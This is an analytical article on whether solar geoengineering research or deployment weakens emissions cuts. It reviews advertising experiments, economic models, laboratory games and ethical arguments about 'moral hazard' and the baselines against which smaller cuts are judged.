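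The first experiment ran for four days in June 2018 and reached 171,607 people, of whom 3,229 liked the page. In one pair of advertisements, the researchers asked whether solar geoengineering, or clean technology in the comparison version, could help address climate change, and invited people to promote "sensible policy". Other pairs referred to "rational policy" or a technological fix. In the largest audience, 1.51% of those who saw the "sensible policy" advertisement for solar geoengineering liked the page, against 1.68% for clean technology, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no significant difference between solar geoengineering and comparison messages in any of the four audiences taken as a whole.

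The exception was a deliberately inflammatory pair, which the researchers called "madmen" after its picture attacking Republican climate policy. One version accused "Big Oil" of still making excuses against climate action, and the other called solar geoengineering its latest excuse. Among people interested in the environment, mentioning geoengineering raised conservatives' rate of likes by 0.61 percentage points and lowered liberals' by 0.74. But the difference arose mainly because liberals liked the version without geoengineering unusually often and conservatives tended to avoid it, so the result is weak evidence of either group's view of geoengineering.

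The other two experiments, in 2019, used longer messages. The version the researchers called "complement" described cooling and told readers not to let it distract them from cutting emissions. The "substitute" version presented cooling as a way to limit climate change without cutting emissions, and asked people to support the organisation's work on it. The table gives the share of people who responded.

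| Response and political leaning | Emissions cuts only | Cooling as complement | Cooling as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, liberals | 2.06% | 0.89% | 1.25% |
| Newsletter, moderates | 1.34% | 0.86% | 0.90% |
| Newsletter, conservatives | 0.75% | 0.51% | 0.65% |
| Likes, liberals | 2.70% | 3.07% | 2.74% |
| Likes, moderates | 2.55% | 3.56% | 2.40% |
| Likes, conservatives | 3.32% | 2.86% | 2.80% |

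Merk and Wagner conclude that there is little or no support for either a moral hazard or its inverse, except with extreme messengers and framings. That fits the first experiment and most of the results for page likes, although moderates liked the page significantly more often after the "complement" message. The newsletter results fit less well, because liberals signed up less than half as often when the advertisement mentioned cooling and warned against distraction, a drop that chance does not explain well. Sign-ups also fell among moderates, but the drop was smaller and the statistical evidence for it weaker.

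The drop is hard to interpret. Merk and Wagner describe it as crowding out engagement with climate action, but they had also planned to treat a *higher* response to the "substitute" message as crowding out, since those people would be choosing cooling over emissions cuts. Messages about removing carbon dioxide from the air reduced sign-ups too, so the cause may not be specific to cooling. The emissions message was shorter and more familiar, and people who follow environmental causes may have found it more appealing. Ignoring an advertisement about stratospheric particles also doesn't show that someone has become less willing to pay a carbon tax.

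The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a brief, sober mention of cooling turns many people against climate action. It is weaker evidence about the effects of repeated exposure over years, or about beliefs that people don't express by clicking. Merk and Wagner acknowledge that they most directly tested behaviour on Facebook.

### From the public to governments

SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* concludes that there is little evidence of an effect on the public, but that the effect on policy remains unclear. Even much better evidence about the public might not settle the effect on policy, because policy and public opinion can change separately. A finance minister may cut a clean energy subsidy because cooling looks cheaper, even if voters' opinions haven't changed. An oil company can cite research on cooling in its lobbying without first persuading the public. Voters might also come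 to care less about emissions while binding targets keep emissions cuts going.

Merk and Wagner accept this, and suggest that the outcome may depend more on vested interests and what policymakers believe the public thinks than on how people respond to information. Wagner said in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that public opinion often matters much less than what vested interests want. An average over Facebook users gives a retired teacher the same weight as the head of a coal company, who has far more influence on climate law.

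### If people do relax

Suppose Lin is right that people respond to cooling by caring less about emissions. Reynolds (2015), in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation Concern*, argues that this would still not justify restricting or prohibiting research if the goal of climate policy is to minimise climate risks. Governments already promote adaptation and other measures that can prompt the same response. A sea wall may encourage people to build houses behind it, but few people think that is a good reason to ban sea walls. Reynolds also argues that smaller emissions cuts could leave people better off on balance, which is a claim about rational substitution. However, he identifies three ways the response could do harm and suggests policies to limit them.

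Partial offset supports his argument as long as the cooling continues. If solar geoengineering reduced climate damage by 40% and higher emissions brought back 15 of those percentage points, damage would still be 25% lower than before. But injections, unlike a seat belt, can stop, and the extra emissions would make the termination shock larger. If they stopped after fifty years, the total harm from the extra emissions could exceed the damage the cooling had prevented.

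Research raises a further difficulty because it does not itself cool the planet. Someone who relaxes after reading about an experiment is like a driver who drives more on hearing that engineers are working on an airbag. The airbag does not yet reduce deaths per mile, so 25% more driving means 25% more deaths. If the airbag arrives soon and works well, it may eventually save more lives than the extra driving took, but if it never arrives, the extra driving will only have done harm. For research, then, the comparison with sea walls supports Reynolds less than his other argument does, which is that the evidence does not show people relaxing.

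## Rational substitution between cooling and emissions cuts

Reynolds's claim that smaller emissions cuts could leave people better off can hold even when everyone is careful and well informed. A planner might know what emissions cuts cost, how much damage warming does and how well cooling works, and want to minimize the total cost to everyone. She would cut emissions until a further cut would cost more than the damage it prevents. If an extra degree does more harm on a hot planet than on a cool one, cooling makes each further cut less valuable, so she would stop sooner.

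Other climate policies substitute for one another in the same way. A sea wall reduces the benefit of preventing the next centimetre of sea-level rise, and a wind farm that has replaced a coal plant reduces the emissions a nuclear plant could prevent. *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction* (Clark, 2025) mentions the economist Joe Aldy's suggestion that solar geoengineering resembles medication for high blood pressure. A patient whose tablets work well gains less from each extra hour of exercise, although exercise has some benefits that tablets don't. Clark thinks opioids are a closer comparison, given the risks and uncertainties of cooling.

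### A planner who can cut and cool

Suppose the planet would warm by 10 units without any climate policy. Emissions cuts of *a* reduce that by *a*, and cooling of *g* reduces it by *g*. Cuts cost *a*²/2, so the first ones are cheap and later ones cost more and more. Damage is half the square of the remaining warming, which gives:

total cost = *a*²/2 + (10 − *a* − *g*)²/2

A small further cut costs *a* per unit and prevents damage of 10 − *a* − *g* per unit. The planner stops cutting when the two are equal, at *a* = (10 − *g*)/2.

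With no cooling, she cuts by 5 and accepts warming of 5. The cuts cost 12.5 and the damage is 12.5, for a total of 25. If she then got 4 units of cooling for free and kept her cuts at 5, warming would fall to 1 and the total cost to 13. But the last unit of cuts would cost about 5 and prevent only about 1 unit of damage. She does better to cut by 3, which leaves warming of 3 and a total cost of 9. Emissions are higher than they were without cooling, but warming and total cost are both lower.

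So she uses half of the cooling to lower the temperature and the other half to save money on cuts. The split is even because the formula gives cuts and damage the same weight. If damage counted for more, she would start with larger cuts but give up more of them for each unit of cooling. If every unit of warming did the same damage, however hot the planet already was, a fixed amount of cooling would not change her cuts, as long as some warming remained. Rational substitution therefore depends on damage growing faster than temperature, which most economists who model climate change assume.

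### Damage that cooling cannot mask

In this example cooling does everything that emissions cuts do, but real cooling would not stop ocean acidification. A second damage term, (10 − *a*)²/2, can represent this harm, which depends on emissions and not on temperature.

Each emissions cut now prevents two kinds of damage. The planner cuts emissions by 6.67 units without cooling and by 5.33 with 4 units of cooling. This drop of 1.33 is smaller than the drop of 2 in the simpler example because cooling weakens only one of her two reasons to cut. Warming falls from 3.33 to 0.67, and the total cost falls from 33.3 to 25.3.

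The difference is greater if she can have as much free cooling as she likes. In the first example, she would choose 10 units and stop cutting emissions. With carbon damage included, she would choose 5 units of cooling and still cut emissions by 5. The claim that cooling could never fully replace emissions cuts depends on harms like these, or on the risks of the cooling itself.

### Cooling that never arrives

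If the planner in the simpler example expects 4 units of cooling but gets none, her cuts of 3 leave warming at 7. The cuts cost 4.5 and the damage is 24.5, for a total of 29. Had she expected no cooling, she would have cut by 5 and the total would have been 25, so her mistake adds 4. The fall in her cuts from 5 to 3 is not enough to show that she made a mistake, because 3 is also the best choice when the cooling does arrive.

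A careful planner would allow for the possibility that the cooling never arrives. If the odds are even and she must settle her cuts beforehand, her best choice is 4. The total cost is then 10 if the cooling arrives and 26 if it doesn't, an average of 18. Relying on the cooling completely, with cuts of 3, gives an average of 19, and so does ignoring it, with cuts of 5. Even though she judged the odds correctly, she will wish afterwards that she had chosen differently, because 3 would have been better with the cooling and 5 without it.

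Research could help her if it showed, before she had to choose, whether cooling would work. She would then cut by 3 if it would work and by 5 if it would not, and the average cost would fall to 17. Her cuts would average 4, the same as without the research. So for a planner who already has an accurate idea of the odds, research does not reduce expected emissions cuts. The drop from 5 to 4 comes earlier, when she first learns that cooling might be possible.

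Real governments may not start with an accurate idea of the odds, and they may hear that a method is promising before they hear about its defects. But in those cases the harm comes from misjudging what the research shows.

### What economists' models find

Economists usually study the choice between cooling and emissions cuts with integrated assessment models, which combine simple models of the climate and the world economy. William Nordhaus developed the best known, DICE, and Clark quotes him suggesting in 1993 that geoengineering could lower the costs of both climate damage and emissions cuts. Keith's earlier review brought moral hazard into the debate. In 2021, he wrote that a benevolent policymaker who balances costs against risks would delay emissions cuts if she expected solar geoengineering to reduce some of those risks.

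Emissions also rise in later models. In one by Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2018), solar geoengineering "unambiguously results in higher emissions" and lower temperatures, as in the planner's example. Heutel and colleagues (2018) found that it lowers the total cost of climate change partly by postponing expensive emissions cuts. In their model, adding solar geoengineering raises peak atmospheric carbon from about 1,780 to about 1,850 billion tonnes.

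Clark converts that increase into emissions. Seventy billion tonnes of carbon make about 257 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If 45% of each tonne emitted stays in the air, people would have to emit roughly 600 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide to cause the increase, or about 15 years of emissions at today's rate. The same increase raises peak carbon by only 4%, partly because the model's best policy without cooling already allows the carbon in the air to reach nearly twice its present level.

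The savings come from a slower move away from fossil fuels. Companies can run power stations to the end of their working lives, coal miners have more time to retrain, and engineers have more time to develop replacements for fossil fuels.

Some integrated assessment models find the cheapest way to keep warming below a fixed limit, rather than weighing damage against cost. In these models, cooling displaces even more emissions cuts. Suppose the planner in the first example must hold warming at 5. Without cooling she must cut emissions by 5, but with 4 units of cooling she needs to cut them by only 1. Warming is 5 either way. With cooling, the total cost is 13, compared with 9 when she was free to choose. The Paris Agreement also sets its goal as a temperature, so a government that used cooling to meet the goal as cheaply as possible would cut emissions less than a planner who also counted the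 damage from warming below the limit.

These models leave out a lot. Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith, who built one of them, conceded in 2021 that their "centralized, benevolent decision-maker is a fiction" and that they had ignored large uncertainties. Including those uncertainties might strengthen the case for emissions cuts, but Clark points out that they would justify caution only while they remained unresolved. If research showed cooling to be safe, the models would again imply slower cuts.

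### The cost of having to continue

A planner who chooses only once also doesn't need to ask how long the cooling must last. Hornigold and Allen (2021), in *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies*, calculate this for an idealised case in which emissions begin to fall steadily when warming reaches a chosen limit. Emissions keep falling at the same rate past zero, as people start removing carbon dioxide from the air. Cooling then has to last 4*T*/*R* years, where *T* is the height of the temperature peak above the limit and *R* is the yearly rate of warming when emissions begin to fall.

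At today's warming rate of about 0.25°C per decade, lowering a peak of 2°C to 1.5°C would take 80 years of cooling. Hornigold and Allen consider this an underestimate. Their fuller simulations suggest at least a century of cooling in most cases, along with very large-scale carbon removal. In the idealised case, cooling lasts twice as long as emissions take to reach zero, so each year of delay adds two years of cooling.

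A longer cooling programme is more likely to fail at some point. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) includes that risk in a model of the world economy. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, which limits how much its owner can lose. Hartzmark and Shue argue that cooling limits climate damage in a similar way. In their main scenario, a country suffering badly from heat starts cooling the planet, or its threat to do so leads others to start. Cooling starts when carbon dioxide reaches about 512 parts per million, compared with 427 today, and then holds warming at 2°C.

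Hartzmark and Shue describe rational substitution when they say that cooling creates "moral hazard" by lowering the best carbon tax. The planner who sets that tax acts for the whole world, knows when the cooling will start and counts every loss. Nobody's conduct is hidden, and there is no insurer.

The best carbon tax equals the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. At 600 parts per million, the tax is about $121 a tonne without cooling. If the cooling is certain never to stop, the tax falls to about $33, because another tonne no longer makes the planet warmer. It stays above zero mainly because carbon dioxide still acidifies the oceans and does other damage that cooling can't offset. Good estimates of that damage are scarce, so Hartzmark and Shue chose a figure that adds $20 a tonne at today's concentration.

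The result changes once the cooling can fail. In the model, it has a 0.5% chance of stopping in any year, and nobody ever restarts it. If it stops, temperatures jump and the economy permanently loses some of its productivity. The loss grows with the warming that the cooling had masked, from about 1% at 600 parts per million to 12.5% at 800. Another tonne of carbon dioxide now does harm by making a possible termination shock worse. Above about 665 parts per million, this harm is so large that the best carbon tax is higher with cooling than without it. A fully informed planner would then have more reason to cut emissions if the world relied on cooling than if it didn't.

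That reversal lies well beyond 512 parts per million, the point at which cooling starts. At that point, the best tax is about 45% lower than it would be without cooling. The prospect of cooling lowers today's best tax by only 3.4%, from about $70 a tonne to $68. This $2 difference explains very little of why actual carbon taxes are so low, although Hartzmark and Shue suggest that the prospect of cooling may help to explain it. The effect is larger if cooling begins earlier. A programme that held warming at 1.5°C would lower today's best tax by about 29%.

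Carbon removal can also substitute for emissions cuts. Suppose someone in the model invents a way to remove 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at almost no cost. The carbon tax falls, companies burn more fossil fuel, and near 644 parts per million the new emissions cancel out the removal. Without another breakthrough, this time in clean energy, the concentration stays near that level and the world has to keep cooling the planet. Cooling also makes inventing carbon removal less profitable at first, but in the main scenario this delays the expected breakthrough by only about a year.

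Hartzmark and Shue find that the world is slightly better off with cooling, a gain worth 0.015% of consumption today and 0.19% when cooling starts. They find the opposite if programmes last only 25 years on average and a shock does more damage at moderate levels of carbon. Some of their assumptions count against cooling, such as that nobody restarts a programme once it stops. But they also leave out any harm from the particles while a programme is running, which favours cooling. They also assume that governments everywhere charge the full carbon tax, though nothing in the politics so far suggests they will.

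### What groups do in the laboratory

Countries have no common planner, and each pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefits with everyone else. Economists model this with games in which players can spend their own money to protect a whole group. In several of these games, adding a cheap cooling option has increased that spending, whereas rational substitution would reduce it.

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, recruited 120 students to play online in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, every player had 100 tokens and could spend any number of them on emissions cuts. The group did best if everyone spent everything, but a purely selfish player would spend nothing. In one version, players could choose an amount of free cooling after seeing the results of the cuts. The highest amount anyone chose applied to the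 whole group. Because players had different preferences, one who wanted little cooling could end up with far too much.

For the first five rounds neither version included cooling, and average spending on cuts was almost the same, at 47.7 and 48.1 tokens. Over the remaining ten rounds it averaged 32.6 tokens without the cooling option and 41.0 with it. Spending fell in both versions, as cooperation usually does in such games, so the cooling option slowed the decline but did not raise spending above its starting level. The rule change in the sixth round may itself have revived some players' interest.

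Cherry and colleagues offer an explanation based on other players' behaviour. The groups chose about 25% more cooling than was best for them, usually because of the player who wanted the most. Larger emissions cuts leave less warming for that player to offset, so players spend on cuts partly to defend against someone else's cooling. A planner who controlled both cuts and cooling would not have this motive.

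*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) describes an experiment in which cooling could fail. It involved 104 people in groups of four, with 200 tokens per group. Each token a group spent on emissions cuts protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so spending 100 removed the threat of loss. If a group spent less than that, any member could deploy free cooling on behalf of all four. Everyone kept their remaining tokens if the cooling worked and lost them all if it failed.

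The table compares what groups spent on cuts with two predictions. The first comes from the researchers' theory and assumes that players are selfish and indifferent to risk. The second follows from the rules of the game and is the amount a planner would spend if she controlled all 200 tokens.

| Chance that cooling works | Selfish players | Planner | Actual spending | Players who chose to release cooling |
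|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling option | 40–50 | 100 | 77.9 | – |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 65.4 | 79.5% |
| 50% | 0 in most cases | 0 or 100 | 93.2 | 15.3% |
| 30% | 40–50 | 100 | 92.3 | 3.1% |
| 10% | 40–50 | 100 | 95.0 | 6.8% |

Without cooling, the planner spends 100 tokens on cutting emissions and keeps the other 100. If cooling had a 90% chance of success, she would keep 180 on average by spending nothing, so she would stop cutting emissions. With an even chance, both choices would leave her with 100 on average, and a cautious planner would prefer to cut emissions because that result is certain. At lower odds, she would ignore the cooling.

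Rational substitution therefore clearly predicts lower spending only in the 90% case, which was also the only case in which groups spent less than they did without cooling. The drop was much smaller than the planner's and could be due to chance. In the other cases, groups moved closer to what a cautious planner would do. Cherry and colleagues present the result as evidence against moral hazard, but it is evidence against rational substitution mainly because people still spent so much when the cooling was almost certain to work.

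Players could have spent more on cuts in the riskier cases because they feared that someone else would release the cooling. When cooling had an even chance of working, about 15% of players chose to release it. If four people decide independently at that rate, the chance that at least one releases it is nearly a half. A player who wants to avoid the gamble has good reason to help the group reach 100 tokens, because that rules out cooling. Groups reached that level in 29% of rounds with the cooling option and in 8% without it. In an earlier game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), cooling could fail but could not make matters worse, and the option did not reduce spending on cuts.

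Real countries could not rule out cooling so easily, because the carbon dioxide already in the air will keep the planet warm even after large emissions cuts. The players were also strangers who could not talk to each other and were competing for about $20 each. Governments negotiate for decades, can threaten each other with sanctions, and answer to voters and industries that gain or lose from climate policy.

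But a more recent experiment suggests that the planner's reasoning matters more as cooling improves. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied how well cooling worked and how certain its effects were. Having cooling available again generally increased spending on emissions cuts, but that spending fell significantly as cooling became more effective and less uncertain. Successful research would improve cooling in both ways, so results from games with crude and frightening versions may be a poor guide to how governments would respond to a refined one.

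In the 2026 experiment, players who stood to gain most from cooling tended to spend less on emissions cuts, while those it was likely to harm spent more to reduce its role. The second group can make up for the first in a game, but among countries that would depend on how much each emits. A small country that feared losing its monsoon could eliminate its emissions and still not offset a slight relaxation of cuts by a large country that expected to benefit.

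## When smaller emissions cuts count as a loss or a wrong

A country that cuts its emissions less because it expects cooling from solar geoengineering has not necessarily made a mistake. The planner in the previous section did that and left everyone better off. Yet official documents state that solar geoengineering must not substitute for emissions cuts. Clark quotes a 2021 US National Academies report whose committee started from the position that cooling is no substitute for emissions cuts and does not make them less urgent. In 2024 the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, warned researchers against presenting cooling as a replacement. Clark argues that this agreement hides a dispute, because people measure substitution from different starting points.

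Almost everyone agrees that cooling should not replace emissions cuts altogether. Clark found a rare exception in Alan Carlin, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency for over 30 years, who wrote in 2007 that reflecting sunlight would be cheaper than cutting emissions and would let fossil fuel use keep growing. If cooling would replace only some cuts, the statement that it must not substitute for emissions cuts has no fixed meaning until someone says which cuts should be protected.

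### One country and three baselines

A hypothetical country would cut its emissions by 50% by 2040 if nobody had ever thought of solar geoengineering. Its government expects the technology to arrive, so it cuts them by 45% instead. Its economists calculate that the best balance of costs and benefits would be a 40% cut with solar geoengineering and a 60% cut without it. The table compares the 45% cut with each of Clark's three baselines.

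| Baseline | Level | The country's 45% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost-effective level, given cooling | 40% | 5 points above | No objectionable delay |
| The level it ought to choose without cooling | 60% | 15 points below | Too little, and cooling is no excuse |
| The level it would in fact reach without cooling | 50% | 5 points below | Cooling has cost 5 points of cuts |

Clark calls the first of these the cost baseline. People who adopt it say that the prospect of cooling does not justify emitting more than the optimal amount, but they include the cooling when they calculate that amount. Economists whose models recommend slower cuts can therefore sincerely say that they oppose substitution. By this standard, the country is doing more than it needs to.

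Clark's "normative counterfactual baseline" is the level of emissions cuts that ought to be chosen without cooling. She finds it more natural than the cost baseline and suspects that most people outside economics have it in mind, though she admits this is a guess. Anyone who adopts it believes that cooling gives a country no good reason to lower its target. The country falls 15 points short of this baseline, but it would have fallen 10 points short without cooling, so a critic who blames cooling for the whole shortfall overstates its effect by 10 points.

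The predicted baseline isolates the 5 points lost because of cooling. Clark mentions it only in a footnote, because she thinks it depends on a judgement about how fast emissions ought to fall. We can measure the 5 points without that judgement, but we need it to say that losing them is bad. If the economists had calculated that 45% was right even without cooling, the country would merely have stopped doing more than it should.

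Other baselines are in use too. Braynen points out that one can compare an insured person's conduct with what she did before she was insured. On that baseline, if the country had already cut its emissions by 30%, its government could describe a 45% cut as progress. Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) criticises some analysts for writing as if the alternative to cooling were climate change with no further emissions cuts. Against that alternative, a 45% cut would look generous, as would a cut of only 10%.

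People who defend cooling sometimes switch baselines in the middle of an argument. According to Morrow and Svoboda, in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, the strongest arguments for allowing cooling concede that an ideally just world would not use it. They rest on the fact that countries are not doing what justice requires, so cooling may be needed to limit the resulting injustice. This reasoning takes the predicted level of cuts as its baseline. Someone who relies on it cannot then dismiss a drop in those cuts by appealing to what a perfectly sensible planner would choose, because a world run by such a planner would not need cooling. Clark makes the related complaint that economic models treat cooling as an ordinary part of climate policy, although its advocates usually present it as a response to failure.

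Cuts can also be measured by their timing or by total emissions. Clark assumes that a delay raises total emissions, but she notes that it need not. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and reduces this steadily to zero over 30 years emits 1.5 billion tonnes in total. If it waits ten years and then cuts steadily to zero over the next ten, it emits the same amount. The second path delays the cuts without adding to total emissions, although a government that has waited ten years may well fail to make such steep cuts.

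### Why the case for cooling also supports slower cuts

Many people want cooling without any relaxation of the emissions target. Clark's most interesting claim is that two of the usual arguments for cooling do not let them stop there. One of these arguments concerns cost, and she adds a third premise to it:

1. Governments ought to adopt policies that reduce costs unless they have an important reason not to.
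2. Solar geoengineering, if deployed safely, would reduce the costs of the warming that past emissions have already locked in.
3. A slower move away from fossil fuels costs less than a faster one, so long as the world can avoid the consequences of the extra emissions.

The first two premises support moving towards deployment. Together with the third, they imply that cooling combined with slower cuts is better than cooling alone, for the same reason that cooling is better than nothing. Economic models that include cooling give the same result.

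The conclusion depends heavily on the condition at the end of the third premise. Cooling would not stop ocean acidification and would carry a risk of termination shock, so a supporter of cooling can accept the argument and still want fairly fast cuts, as the planner did once she included carbon damage in her calculations. But the supporter cannot easily claim that cooling, once shown to be safe, gives no reason to cut emissions more slowly.

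The other argument appeals to justice. It holds that governments ought to adopt policies that benefit the worst off, again unless they have an important reason not to, and that solar geoengineering would benefit them. David Keith and Joshua Horton made an early version of this case in 2016. Clark adds that a slower energy transition would help poor people further, again provided the consequences are avoided, because economic growth still requires steel, concrete, aluminium and shipping, which produce a lot of carbon dioxide.

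This version is weaker, because a slower transition might not help the poor. Burning coal also pollutes the air they breathe, and Clark accepts that her conclusion fails if faster cuts would do them more good. And if a poor country needs high-carbon cement to build roads and housing, rich countries could cut their emissions faster to make room. Concern for the worst off therefore doesn't require the world as a whole to cut emissions more slowly, let alone people in rich countries to fly more.

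Clark does not think either argument is refuted just because it supports slower cuts. A slower transition can bring large benefits, and some ways of cutting emissions quickly would be appalling. Someone who wants to keep the original target therefore has to give a reason beyond an environmentalist's conviction.

### What later generations would inherit

Clark's own explanation starts with a comparison that supporters of cooling like to make between it and painkillers. A painkiller does not treat an injury, but nobody thinks patients should suffer while waiting for physiotherapy to work. Clark recalls a promotional video that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, sent to over 15,000 doctors in 1998, in which a construction worker said the drug had let him return to work. If heavy lifting had injured his back, the drug would help him keep injuring it, and he would need more of the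 drug to mask the pain.

Addiction does harm beyond the withdrawal symptoms, because addicts organise their lives around the next dose and neglect other things. Clark fears a similar harm if governments use cooling so that they can emit more. Their successors would have to keep up the cooling until they had removed the extra carbon dioxide from the air, and the additional emissions would make that removal take longer.

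Removal on this scale would take a lot of energy. Clark cites an estimate that machines capturing 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the upper end of what models assume, would need about 300 exajoules a year. That is over half the energy the world uses now, and about a quarter of what it might use in 2100. Most of the 300 exajoules would go on removing emissions that have nothing to do with cooling, so the figure overstates the burden Clark is worried about. A fairer estimate would count only the 600 billion tonnes of extra emissions that she derives from one economic model. Removing that much at the same rate would take 20 years and 6,000 exajoules, more than ten years of the world's present energy use. Later generations could otherwise use this energy for homes, schools and hospitals.

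One reply is that later generations may gain as well. A slower transition saves money now, and if people invest the savings, their descendants will be richer. Scott (2018), in *Ethics of Climate Engineering*, reports that the Canadian company Carbon Engineering expected to capture carbon dioxide for $94 to $232 a tonne, although it had not yet tested its process at large scale. Suppose a government forgoes a cut costing $70 a tonne and invests the $70. At 2% a year above inflation, the money grows to about $340 in 80 years, which would pay for removing the tonne and leave some for the cooling. At 1%, it grows to only about $155, which may not cover the removal.

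Slower cuts don't guarantee that the present generation will invest the money it saves. If it spends the money on cheaper flights, its descendants inherit the carbon dioxide and no fund to remove it. Even a large fund might not belong to the people who were harmed. Investments made in Germany or Japan would not automatically compensate a farmer in Mali whose rains had changed, and money is a poor substitute for a coral reef that has died.

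Clark accepts that a carbon removal industry could also bring later generations jobs and inventions. But she answers that they would have no real choice about it, because the alternatives would be a termination shock or cooling that became riskier the longer it continued. Every generation inherits debts, cities and a climate it did not choose, so lack of choice can't be the whole objection. But most inheritances are less dangerous to give up; a country can abandon an old railway, for example, and lose little else.

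The argument is therefore strongest where the present generation keeps the savings and leaves later generations with cooling that nobody can safely stop. It counts against combining cooling with slower emissions cuts, but Clark says it does not settle whether to research cooling or eventually use it. She thinks modellers should say openly that their results support a slower transition, and is inclined to think they should stop including cooling in calculations of the cheapest or best climate policy. These recommendations are in tension, because if modellers left cooling out, finance ministries could still do the calculation themselves, with less public scrutiny.

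### Where the wrong lies

Clark gives a reason why slower cuts would be wrong, but many critics offer only the phrase "moral hazard", which sounds like a reason because of the word "moral". Wagner and Merk complain that the label makes any trade-off between cooling and emissions cuts look like a moral failing. McCaffrey's *The Morals of Moral Hazard* finds no consensus on what the term implies morally, even in its original setting.

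In *Moral Hazards* (2005), Benjamin Hale argued that people who take more risks once they are insured are not deceiving, cheating or stealing from anyone. His *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering* (2010) sets out the usual argument against any kind of rescue. People who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful. They respond by changing their behaviour, "which is wrong", and so nobody should offer them the rescue. The first step is economics, but the second makes a moral judgement without supporting it. Hale goes through fifteen versions of the objection to geoengineering and thinks that each needs a further claim about what exactly is wrong.

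Smaller emissions cuts could be wrong because of their consequences. Hale replies that if cooling removes the harm that emissions do, it also removes this reason for objecting to them. His argument doesn't fully apply to real cooling, which leaves some harms in place and adds others. But he is right that a critic who cares only about consequences has to count all of them, including the harm that cooling prevents, and may find that on balance they favour cooling.

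A critic could instead object to people's motives. They might argue that a country that relies on cooling is shirking its fair share of the work, or exempting itself from a rule it expects others to keep. Or they might object on grounds of character, for instance that cooling would encourage greed or arrogance toward nature. Hale thinks critics who hold these views tend to assume that everyone shares them. A supporter of cooling who sees nothing wrong with the motive or trait will not change her mind on hearing that cooling encourages it.

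Hale doesn't dismiss such views. He thinks it would still matter how much fuel people burned even if scrubbers on cars and factories cleaned up all the emissions, for reasons other than risk, harm or cost. Someone who agrees with him has an objection to geoengineering that better technology could not answer. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* separates objections of this kind from fears about outcomes, but reports that people who accuse biologists of "playing God" often say, when pressed, that they are worried about specific risks. Some people who call geoengineering arrogant may also be worried about specific risks, in which case evidence about those risks should affect their objection.

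Braynen agrees with Hale that moral hazard isn't always wrong but denies that it is morally neutral. He thinks it is like power, which can be legitimate or illegitimate but always needs a justification. He imagines two honest people who insure mobile phones. They know that 4 in 100 phones break, and they set prices high enough to survive 5. Their customers become less careful, 8 in 100 phones break, and the business fails. No customer lied or cheated, but the insurers had to pay for carelessness they had not agreed to cover.

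In another of Braynen's examples, greater risk-taking is a good thing. Poor parents let their children play school sports only when the children have medical insurance. The insured children run more risk of injury, but if every child is entitled to play, justice requires both the insurance and the extra risk. Similarly, if cooling led a poor country to emit more so that it could build hospitals and housing, those emissions would be easier to justify than the same amount from a rich country's holiday flights.

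Unlike an insurer, later generations and vulnerable countries have not agreed to bear the risk, so in Braynen's view anyone who relaxes their efforts to cut emissions must justify doing so. Scott reaches a similar conclusion. He treats moral hazard as one premise in an argument that also needs a claim about the temptation to procrastinate and a principle of justice or fairness. Rich countries caused most of the problem and can best protect themselves from it, so if they gamble on a technology that then fails, other people suffer most. Scott adds that the objection assumes politics is the more trustworthy route, which three decades of climate negotiations have given some reason to doubt.

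### When cooling with slower cuts is worse than no cooling

A critic who relies on consequences still has to show that the result would be worse overall. Morrow (2014), in *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, noticed that most writers argued about whether research would weaken emissions cuts, and few asked why that would be bad. He accepts that cooling might justify somewhat smaller cuts if it were effective enough. He measures outcomes against the "baseline portfolio", the mix of climate policies that governments would choose if research went no further. For the invented country, this means comparing 45% cuts plus whatever cooling the research leads to with 50% cuts and none of that cooling.

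Clark credits Morrow with three scenarios in which solar geoengineering combined with slower emissions cuts would be worse than neither researching nor deploying geoengineering. Morrow uses three ethical perspectives to describe which mixes of policy would be worse than that baseline. The general danger is that governments will scale back their emissions cuts too far or plan the change badly.

With carbon damage included, 4 units of free cooling lowered the planner's best level of emissions cuts from 6.67 units to 5.33 and the total cost from 33.3 to 25.3. Cutting less than 5.33 units would waste part of the benefit, but the world would still be better off than without cooling until cuts fell to about 3 units, less than half their original level. Critics who count every lost tonne of emissions cuts as a defeat and supporters who assume that any cooling is a gain both overlook the range between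 3 and 5.33.

Bad planning can do damage with a much smaller reduction in emissions cuts. If the planner gives up only a fifth of her cuts, lowering them to 5.33, and the cooling never arrives, the total comes to 36, which is worse than if she had never heard of cooling. Timing also matters, because a government that builds new coal plants before anyone knows whether cooling works cannot easily reverse the decision.

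A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A mix of policies could lower the world's costs and still leave one region without reliable rain. Someone who adds up costs and benefits would accept that mix, but it would be unacceptable to anyone who thinks that people have a right to secure food and water, or that the worst off should have priority.

In *Mitigation deterrence and the 'moral hazard'*, McLaren (2016) points out that whether smaller emissions cuts count as a loss or a wrong depends on two things. One is the goal of climate policy. Cooling can replace most of the planner's cuts if she only has to keep warming below a fixed limit, but fewer if she also has to protect the oceans from acidification. It can't replace any of them if the goal is to end the use of fossil fuels. Reynolds's case against restricting research also depends on a particular goal, since it assumes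 that the aim is to minimise climate risks.

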